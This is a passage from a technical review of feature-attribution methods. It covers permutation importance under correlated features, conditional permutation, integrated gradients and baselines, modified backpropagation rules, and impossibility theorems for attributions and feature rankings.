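where $n$ is now the number of test rows. The squares of feature $j$ have cancelled, since shuffling a column does not change its sum of squares.

As $n$ grows, most of what is left averages out. The shuffled values are unrelated to the other features, and the noise is unrelated to everything. What remains is the product of feature $j$ with the model's error on the other features. If $u$ holds the coefficients that predict feature $j$ from the others, and $\Sigma_{-j}$ is the covariance matrix of those others, the score tends to

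$$2\,\hat w_j\,u^{\top}\Sigma_{-j}(w_{-j}-\hat w_{-j}).$$

For an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others, $u=0$ and the limit is zero. With correlation, the limit is generally nonzero. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the fitted weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The irrelevant feature's score tends to $2\cdot0.1\cdot0.9\cdot0.1=0.018$. The relevant feature scores about 1.64, so the ranking is still correct. However, a test of whether the score differs from zero can mislead, because with enough test rows it will detect 0.018.

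In a single training run, the limit can also be negative. Its average over training sets is positive, because when least squares gives too little weight to one of two positively correlated features, it tends to give too much to the other. By the usual formula for least-squares errors, this average is roughly $2\rho^2\sigma^2/\big((1-\rho^2)\,n_{\text{train}}\big)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With 100 training rows and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.085 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.007 at 0.5. More test data doesn't remove the bias, but more training data reduces it if the linear model is correctly specified.

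### The score as a sum of Sobol indices

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, ask what permutation importance measures when the forest has learned the true function $m$. They assume that every combination of feature values has a positive density, so with enough data no shuffled row is far from the training rows. This rules out extrapolation, so any remaining odd behavior in the score must come from its definition.

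They prove that Breiman's version of the score, and the version in the popular Python library scikit-learn, tend to the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(X)\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{A}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(\tilde X)\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{B}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[m(X)\mid X_{-j}]-\mathbb{E}[m(\tilde X)\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big]}_{C},$$

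where $\tilde X$ is the row with feature $j$ shuffled. Term $A$ is the explained variance that would be lost without the feature. Divided by the variance of the outcome, it is the total Sobol index, a standard measure in the analysis of computer simulations, and it corresponds to need. Term $B$ is the same quantity calculated as if feature $j$ were independent of the others. Term $C$ measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction when the other features stay fixed. It is zero if the features are independent and grows with their dependence. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

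The terms are easy to calculate for $m(X)=X_1+X_2$ when the features are normal with variance 1. Normal features do not satisfy the theorem's assumption about densities, but the algebra is the same. The score of $X_1$ divides as follows.

| Correlation | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |

As the correlation rises, $C$ grows by as much as $A$ falls, so the total stays at 2, consistent with Hooker and Mentch's theorem. Bénard and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever the outcome is a sum of separate effects. The limit is then twice the variance of the feature's own effect. They consider this limit quite suitable for ranking features, but not for choosing a small set of them.

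Interactions upset this balance. In their example, the outcome is $1.5X_1X_2$ plus noise if $X_3$ is positive, and $X_4X_5$ plus noise if it is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.6 between $X_4$ and $X_5$. The total Sobol index is 0.47 for $X_3$, 0.10 for $X_4$ and $X_5$, and 0.07 for $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theoretical permutation scores, on a comparable scale, are 0.47 for $X_3$, 0.21 for $X_4$ and $X_5$, and 0.64 for $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore rank last by total Sobol index but first by permutation score, and term $C$ accounts for about two-thirds of that score. These numbers assume that the forest has learned the function perfectly, so model error does not explain the difference in ranking.

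A forest trained on 3,000 rows gave $X_1$ a score of 0.24, far below the theoretical 0.64. Bénard and colleagues attribute the gap to extrapolation, since the strong correlation leaves regions without training data. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are large with opposite signs, the true function takes extreme values absent from the training data, so the forest's predictions change too little. Extrapolation makes permutation scores unreliable, and it can lower them, as it does here, or raise them, as in Hooker and Mentch's example.

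Permutation importance also depends on the software used to compute it. One option in the R package randomForestSRC scores the forest as a whole on out-of-bag rows, and the limit of the resulting importance omits term $B$. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get different rankings from what both call permutation importance.

### Conditional permutation and refitting

The usual remedies avoid evaluating the model on rows unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues compare three of them. Conditional permutation keeps the model and draws new values of the feature given the rest of the row. The leave-one-covariate-out score drops the feature and refits the model. Permuting and refitting shuffles feature $j$ in the training data and trains a new model $f^{\pi,j}$ on the result. Its score is the new model's loss, $\sum_i L\big(y_i,f^{\pi,j}(x_i)\big)$, minus the original model's loss.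 The new model has as many inputs as the original, which makes the two easier to compare statistically.

One can also draw conditional values and then train a new model on them.

Under squared error, and with the best possible predictors, all of these remedies target term $A$, the variance that feature $j$ explains once the others are known, up to a factor of 2. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove this for conditional permutation, whose score equals exactly $2A$ for any model that predicts perfectly. The remedies therefore measure a different quantity, need, in addition to removing an error from ordinary permutation importance.

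The difference is largest for features that can replace each other. In the example $m(X)=X_1+X_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, dropping either feature and refitting raises the error by only 0.19, because the other feature compensates for most of the loss. Dropping both raises it by 3.8. At a correlation of 0.99, dropping one raises the error by 0.02, and if the features are exact copies, the error doesn't change. An analyst who discarded every feature with a score near zero would discard both copies and lose all the information they share.

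Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect and suggest removing correlated features in pairs to detect it. Chamma and colleagues also acknowledge it, trace it to the definition of conditional importance, and advise removing near-duplicates beforehand or testing features in groups.

Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest on 14 features from a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but low when the forest was refitted after permuting. The dataset also includes a "feels like" temperature, so a forest can do without the measured one. Both rankings may be right, because the first reflects which features the trained forest responded to and the second reflects which features a forest could do without.

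For finding out whether a feature is needed, conditional permutation has better guarantees than ordinary permutation. Chamma and colleagues prove that the conditional score of an irrelevant feature tends to zero as the training and test sets grow, under regularity conditions on the model. In their linear example, only the test set has to grow. They also trained neural networks to predict age from brain scans and social data on 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank. Ordinary permutation marked 66 brain measurements as important, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. No one knows which of the 16 carry information of their own, so the comparison illustrates how much the choice of method can matter but doesn't settle which selection is better.

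These guarantees depend on drawing from the right conditional distribution, which an analyst has to estimate. A common method predicts feature $j$ from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. This can produce impossible values. For example, if a feature never exceeds 1, a prediction of 0.98 plus an error of 0.05 from another row gives 1.03. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal scale, shuffle the errors there, and convert back, which keeps every value within the observed range. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the original rows if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features, which is a strong assumption for real data.

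Refitting requires a training run for every feature, and in permute-and-refit the shuffled column loses its correlation with the other features. Hooker and colleagues report simulations in which this loss caused useless features to test as significant far more often than the intended 5%. Drawing from the true conditional distribution brought the rate back to about 5%, so they recommend both drawing conditional values and refitting. Bénard and colleagues avoid the extra training runs in random forests with Sobol-MDA, which ignores the splits on feature $j$, recomputes the leaf averages from the training rows, and provably converges to the total Sobol index.

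### Whether the fitted model is the right target

One could object that ordinary permutation importance is not wrong. The forest in the two-feature example does predict 0.3 at $(0.1,0.9)$, so its output depends on $x_2$, and the score reflects this. Hooker and colleagues concede part of the point. They treat a score as an estimate of what the same calculation would give for the true function, and they explicitly set aside the "model audit", which aims to describe a fixed, fitted model.

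Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, take an auditor's view that importance scores should describe the fitted model. If the model is poor, its scores will mislead people about the world, but they attribute this to the model rather than the scores. They consider the low scores that conditional methods give to correlated features just as worrying as extrapolation. If a model includes an exact copy of a feature, a conditional draw for either copy can only return its existing value, so no prediction changes and the score is zero, however heavily the model weights that feature. A lender could therefore hide its model's reliance on a sensitive feature from a conditional method by including the feature twice.

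The reply therefore succeeds against conditional permutation as a measure of use. It is a weaker defence of ordinary permutation, because much of the use that the score describes may occur only on rows that never arise. If those rows describe pregnant men, that use doesn't matter to anyone who relies on the model. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two instruments and the second fails, the forest will receive rows like $(0.1,0.9)$, and its predictions will be wrong in the way the score indicated. None of these theorems can establish whether the correlation will hold where the model is used.

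Zhu and Apley want a score that describes the model without extrapolating, so they do not defend ordinary permutation either. To compute their score, they change a feature in small steps near the actual rows, add up the resulting changes in the prediction along paths through the data, and take the variance of the totals. In a linear model with features of variance 1, the score is the feature's squared coefficient, whatever the correlation.

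The ordinary score can be far above the conditional one even when the model's predictions for the shuffled rows are perfectly accurate. In a linear model with two features of variance 1, coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the ordinary score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.38. Some researchers take such a gap as a sign that extrapolation has inflated the ordinary score, as in the discussion of simulation results in *TRIP* (2025), but the linear case is a reason for caution.

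## Proofs about gradient attributions in neural networks

Errors in gradient attributions depend on where one takes the derivative, which baseline one compares the input with, how the signal passes back through the layers, and which output one differentiates. The biases of impurity and permutation importance don't apply, because gradient attributions use neither splits nor shuffled rows.

### Saturation

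Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the basic problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the derivative is therefore 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the network's only feature a score of zero, even though that feature raised the output from 0 to 1.

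Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting derivatives on the way to the input. From a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so

$$\mathrm{IG}(2)=(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2\cdot\tfrac12=1.$$

This is the whole rise in the output. But if the baseline is 2, the factor in front of the integral is $2-2=0$, so the score is zero again.

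| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network uses $x$.

In practice, a sum replaces the integral and adds a smaller error. With 20 steps, only nine of the points lie on the slope, and the score is 0.9, compared with 0.993 for 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they don't.

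### The choice of baseline

For images, the usual baseline is black. A black pixel then has the same value in the input and the baseline, so the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, and the pixel gets zero attribution however strongly it affects the network's output. This is a serious flaw when dark regions are evidence for the prediction, as a dark patch of skin might be in a model that detects skin cancer.

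Suppose a network detects an edge between a dark pixel and a bright one by computing $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2(1-x_1)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the input $(0,1)$, the output is 1. From a black baseline, only the bright pixel changes along the path, so the scores are $(0,1)$. From a white baseline, only the dark pixel changes, so the scores are $(1,0)$. A mid-grey baseline gives each pixel 0.375. These scores add up to 0.75, which is the difference between the output for the input, 1, and the output at the grey baseline, 0.25.

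Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero. That rules out grey here but doesn't decide between black and white. They add that the baseline should contain no signal at all, since one can also get a zero output for "elephant" by making a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope, and the scores might then reflect that change. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this second condition. They prefer black partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason to do with appearance and not with accuracy. (For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.)

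Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and examples drawn from the training data as possible baselines. Averaging the scores over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one baseline. In the edge example, averaging over the black and white baselines gives each pixel a score of one half, which seems right for an edge. The analyst still has to choose which baselines to average over, and no theorem here determines that choice.

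### What the axioms guarantee

The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues use six:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
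- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for $af_1+bf_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $f_2$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences from a reference input. LRP starts from the output and, at each layer, divides a neuron's share of the output among its inputs according to how much each contributed.

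To show the failure, Sundararajan and colleagues write one function in two ways. Let $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, the most common nonlinear function in these networks, and let

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal zero when $x_1$ is below 1, and when $x_1$ is above 1 they subtract the same amounts, so they agree everywhere. At $(3,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $f$ but $(2,-1)$ for $g$, because it works through each function's intermediate steps, which differ. SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, do satisfy implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*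 (2023).

The axioms also restrict which attribution methods are possible. A path method integrates the output's derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. Eric Friedman proved in 2004, for the problem of dividing costs in economics, that only path methods and averages of them over several paths satisfy dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry. For example, if $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets all the credit, although the two features play the same role. For any path that raises one feature ahead of another, their proof constructs a function in which two features play the same role but receive different attributions.

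The theorem does not cover methods that average over paths, such as SHAP with a single baseline, where each path switches the features on one at a time. For $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(1,0)$ and SHAP gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

They also claim that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts caused by the method, which seems too strong. In the edge example, integrated gradients satisfies every axiom with a black baseline and with a white one, but the two rankings are opposite. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and sensitivity applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline. The axioms also don't require the points on the path to look like real data. A straight line from black to a photograph passes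 through very dim copies of the photograph, and the network's response to those may have little to do with its response to the original.

Researchers have therefore proposed other paths. Sarpong and Commey mention paths that adapt to the network, pass through blurred versions of the image, or are defined by a generative model. These may stay closer to realistic images, but by the uniqueness theorem, any fixed path other than the straight line violates symmetry.

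### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, change the scale of a network's inputs and then cancel the change inside the network. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input, and replace $b$ by $b-w^\top m$. Then

$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b,$$

so the neuron's value is the same as before, and so is everything computed from it. The new network gives the same predictions and has the same gradients. The argument requires only that the first layer have bias terms $b$, so it applies to trained and untrained networks alike.

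Adding a constant $m_i$ to feature $i$, and adjusting the network so that its output stays the same, changes gradient times input by $m_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, and built a second one for pixels from $-1$ to 0. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero in the first network and every white pixel a score of zero in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros has the same problem, because zero means black on one scale and white on the other. In the saturation example, moving the scale down by 1 turns the input 2 into 1 and makes the zero baseline stand for the old value 1, so the integrated gradients score falls from 1 to 0.

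The result also covers LRP, which implicitly uses a reference of zero, and SmoothGrad when it averages the maps of an affected method. The plain gradient doesn't change, and neither does guided backpropagation, a variant that produces cleaner pictures.

With a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data, integrated gradients gives the same attributions after this shift, because the baseline moves with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then chose a less uniform shift $m$, based on a hand-drawn cat. The predictions again stayed the same, but the integrated gradients map for a digit showed a cat, whether the baseline was zero or the lowest pixel value.

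If the analyst shifts the baseline for integrated gradients together with the data, the difference $(x+m)-(x'+m)$ is still $x-x'$, and the scores don't change for any $m$, including the cat. The example doesn't violate implementation invariance either, since the two networks give the same output only for inputs that differ by $m$. The result is therefore best understood as a warning about baselines defined by a number, such as "all zeros", without regard to what that number means in the data. Gradient times input can't be corrected this way because its reference is always zero.

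Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data before computing attributions, but warn that this cancels only the shifts it is designed for. If a report gives the baseline as zero without describing the preprocessing, readers do not have enough information to interpret the scores.

### Rules that modify backpropagation

A plain gradient map of an image usually looks like noise. Several methods produce much cleaner pictures by changing how the signal travels back through the network. In an ordinary gradient, the signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative signal to zero along the way. The resulting map often looks like a sketch of the object.

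Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation can approximately return the input image, whichever class it is used to explain. They analyse a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters to every patch of the image, followed by a layer that computes the class scores. The result holds when all the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and there are enough filters.

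The proof concerns a single patch. A filter is active if it points less than 90 degrees away from the patch. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, so the sideways parts of the active ones cancel on average, leaving a vector that points along the patch. For example, if eight filters are spaced evenly around a circle and the patch points along one of them, the active filters are that one and the two at 45 degrees on either side. Their sum points exactly along the patch.

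Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, so it computes a weighted average of the active filters in which all the weights are positive. This average reproduces each image patch up to scale, and the patches together reproduce the image. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the contributions cancel and leave only noise. The noisy map is still specific to the class, because it depends on that class's weights.

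The number of filters this requires depends on filter size, not image size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands of filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a network with 64 convolutional filters gave a better picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden neurons. The same analysis covers DeconvNet if the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. DeconvNet is an older method that drops negative signals but ignores which neurons were active.

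The argument is only approximate for trained weights, which are not random. Trained filters respond mainly to patterns such as edges, so the map shows the parts of the image that remain after this filtering. Nie and colleagues argue that the filtering is nearly the same for all classes, citing the similar distributions of the weights for two neurons in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. A larger check over 10,000 images supports this claim, since the plain gradient maps for two random classes differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps did.

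*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a different proof for another group of rules. The $z^+$ rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one common version of LRP all use it. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying by many such matrices makes different starting relevance vectors converge to the same direction.

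For example, suppose that every layer applies

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts on either a "cat" neuron, $(1,0)$, or a "dog" neuron, $(0,1)$, one layer changes these vectors to $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$. After three layers, they are $(0.504,0.496)$ and $(0.496,0.504)$, so the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. Matrices with negative entries do not always make vectors converge like this. For example, $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns every vector by 45 degrees, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

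The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of layers whose matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the whole image because each neuron takes input from only a small region. Real networks are finite, so Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence by sending random signals back from the last layer. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the resulting directions reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. These rules included guided backpropagation, which the theorem does not cover. The convergence also fits the randomisation experiments, in which maps from these methods barely changed when researchers replaced the weights of the last layers.

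DeepLIFT did not converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, the method converged as the theorem predicts. The basic version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions, did not converge either. In networks with ReLUs, this version amounts to gradient times input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that a close variant of basic LRP and one form of DeepLIFT are gradients with a modified derivative at each nonlinear step.

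Developers of LRP have tried to restore its sensitivity to the class, for example by using the basic rule in the final layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the final layers could then brighten or darken whole regions of the map, but couldn't change which details stood out within them. They add that this insensitivity may do little harm in some applications. If signs of Alzheimer's disease appear as local texture throughout a brain scan, a map that doesn't depend on the last layers can still highlight them.

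Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the result of Nie and colleagues. Their first theorem requires random weights that favour no direction, but the weights need not be Gaussian. It covers guided backpropagation, the $z^+$ rule and RectGrad, because all three drop terms from the backward pass in a way that brings the signal closer to the layer's activations. A second theorem, for deeper networks, states that the final map resembles the input more closely when the signal reaching a layer resembles that layer's activations than when the signal is random. This theorem assumes that the weight vectors within a layer have equal length and are at right angles to each other. In VGG-16 this was nearly true of random weights and less true of trained ones, and the trained network's maps did resemble the input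 less.

Zheng and colleagues dispute Sixt and colleagues' explanation. They argue that if later layers had no influence, deleting most of their weights would not change the map, but when they tried this, the map lost much of its content. This is good evidence that the later layers have some influence, but weaker evidence against the theorem, which concerns infinitely many layers and whose conditions may fail once most of the weights are zero.

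Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show what information the network used, rather than scoring the pixels. This is plausible for trained networks, because background details that don't activate the higher layers disappear from the map. But their main theorem is about random networks, for which the map reproduces the input even though the network has learned nothing. Neither account supports using these maps to explain why a network scored one class above another.

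### Class scores and probabilities

An image classifier usually computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Many attributions explain the score rather than the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each score.

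If a network ends in a softmax, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score can change the gradients of the scores without changing any probability. No other assumption is needed. For example, if a two-class network has scores $f_1=x_1$ and $f_2=0$, the gradient of the first score is $(1,0)$. Adding $g(x)=10x_2$ to both scores changes that gradient to $(1,10)$, so $x_2$ looks ten times as important as $x_1$, although it has no effect on any probability. Someone who controls the network could choose $g$ to make its saliency maps show almost anything.

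Integrated gradients has the same weakness when applied to a class score, which is Sarpong and Commey's convention for classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues define it for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, which avoids the weakness because the two networks then compute the same function. Using the difference between two class scores also avoids it, since $g$ cancels. The gradient of the usual training loss, $-\log p_i$, avoids it too.

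This proves only what is possible and leaves open what happens in ordinary training. It also raises the question of why gradients of class scores often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. The gradient would then show how to make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from others. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra penalty that made the scores a better or worse model of the data. Classifiers whose scores modeled the data better had clearer gradients. Their gradients were even better than the standard network's own at finding pixels that the standard network did not need.

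That last result is hard to explain if a gradient mainly describes the network it comes from. The penalties also lowered accuracy, from 78% to between 72% and 77%, so the networks differed in more than the quality of their scores. Srinivas and Fleuret present their account as a possible explanation and leave open why standard training would produce such scores.

### Noisy gradients

Even the gradient of the loss can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. They also note that when a network is very confident, the true gradient of the loss is close to zero, so even a little noise can dominate it.

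The ripple barely affects integrated gradients. By completeness, it adds only the difference between its values at the input and at the baseline, which is at most $2\epsilon$, or 0.002. SmoothGrad also reduces the ripple's effect, because averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's derivative by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is $e^{-50}$ for $\sigma=0.001$. But neither method removes a smooth addition to the class scores such as $10x_2$, whose derivative is the same everywhere.

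## Proofs that limit several attribution methods at once

Some limits on attribution follow from properties that several methods share, or from summarizing everything a model does with a feature in one number. Because these limits do not depend on how a method computes its scores, they apply to both SHAP and integrated gradients, and some also apply to permutation importance.

### Complete and linear methods

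*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be relied on to show how a model's output changes when a feature changes a little. A refused loan applicant, for example, could not rely on them to learn whether a slightly higher income would raise her score.

The proof requires completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction at the baseline. (SHAP usually uses the average prediction over the training data in place of the prediction at a single baseline.) Linearity here means that whenever the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues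 expect a similar result for observational SHAP but do not prove one.

With a single feature, completeness determines the score. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, the score must be $f(1)-f(0)$, whatever the slope at 1. Each model below consists of straight lines between the points shown.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score | Effect of raising the feature from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
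| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | output rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | output falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | output rises steeply |

An applicant who sees a score of 0.5 for income can't tell whether the model is A, B or C. Income gets a score of zero for model D, although D responds to income more strongly than the other three do.

The same construction works in general, for any behaviour near the input and any score. We fix the model's behaviour in a small interval around the input, then tilt the line outside that interval until the average output over the baseline gives the chosen score. If there are more features, the model can ignore them, and linearity reduces the problem to a single feature. The argument needs a baseline with some weight outside the interval, since otherwise tilting the line would not change the average.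 It also needs a class of models that contains these bent lines, as neural networks of moderate size do. It fails for linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere.

Now suppose an auditor has a rule that takes the attributions and decides whether a model responds to a feature. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of clearing a model that does not respond, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of flagging one that does. Since the construction produces models of both kinds with identical attributions, the rule has to treat them alike, and

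$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. No rule based on the attributions alone comes with a better guarantee.

This result describes the worst case over all models in the class, and ordinary training might rarely produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common. One is a calculation for very simple models, such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, with a baseline of mean 0 and variance 0.75, the score is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The score and slope have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

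The other is an experiment with neural networks, ten trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. The researchers varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. On some of the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better. On images every method was near chance, but the features there were single pixels, which few users would ask about.

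SHAP and integrated gradients seem to have been built for a different question, which is how the prediction came to differ from the baseline. In the saturated network discussed earlier, integrated gradients gave the feature a score of 1 and the gradient gave it 0, and 0 is the correct answer to a question about small changes. But people do use SHAP and integrated gradients to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

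### Repeated queries

Their own proposal is to fix the question first and then run the model many times. To find out whether a model responds to a feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, draw $n$ random values from that range, and flag the model if the output ever changes. This never flags a model that ignores the feature. If the output can change no faster than a rate $L$, then a change of size $\epsilon$ somewhere in the range must leave traces on either side, over a stretch about $2\epsilon/L$ wide. The sensitivity is therefore

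$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of 90%. The same calculation for 20 features gives about 200 million. The method also requires a value for $L$, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Still, it comes with a guarantee that SHAP and integrated gradients would lack even if $L$ were known.

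### Rankings of collinear features

A score can also describe one model correctly but mislead anyone who expects it to hold for the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of collinear (strongly correlated) features across repeated trainings of the same kind of model. The paper is a preprint dated 22 May 2026 by self-described independent researchers. Its title page lists no journal or conference, so it is best treated as not peer-reviewed. It also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

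The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

Suppose two equally good models disagree about features $j$ and $k$, with $j$ scoring higher in the first model and $k$ in the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place $k$ above $j$, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

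The proof is sound and very short, and its importance depends almost entirely on whether such a pair of models exists. A pair exists if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the learning method has no built-in preference between them, because swapping the two inputs then turns one good model into another. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. In the preprint's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, retraining reversed the order of correlated features in 18.7% of comparisons, well below the 50% that the theory gives for interchangeable features.

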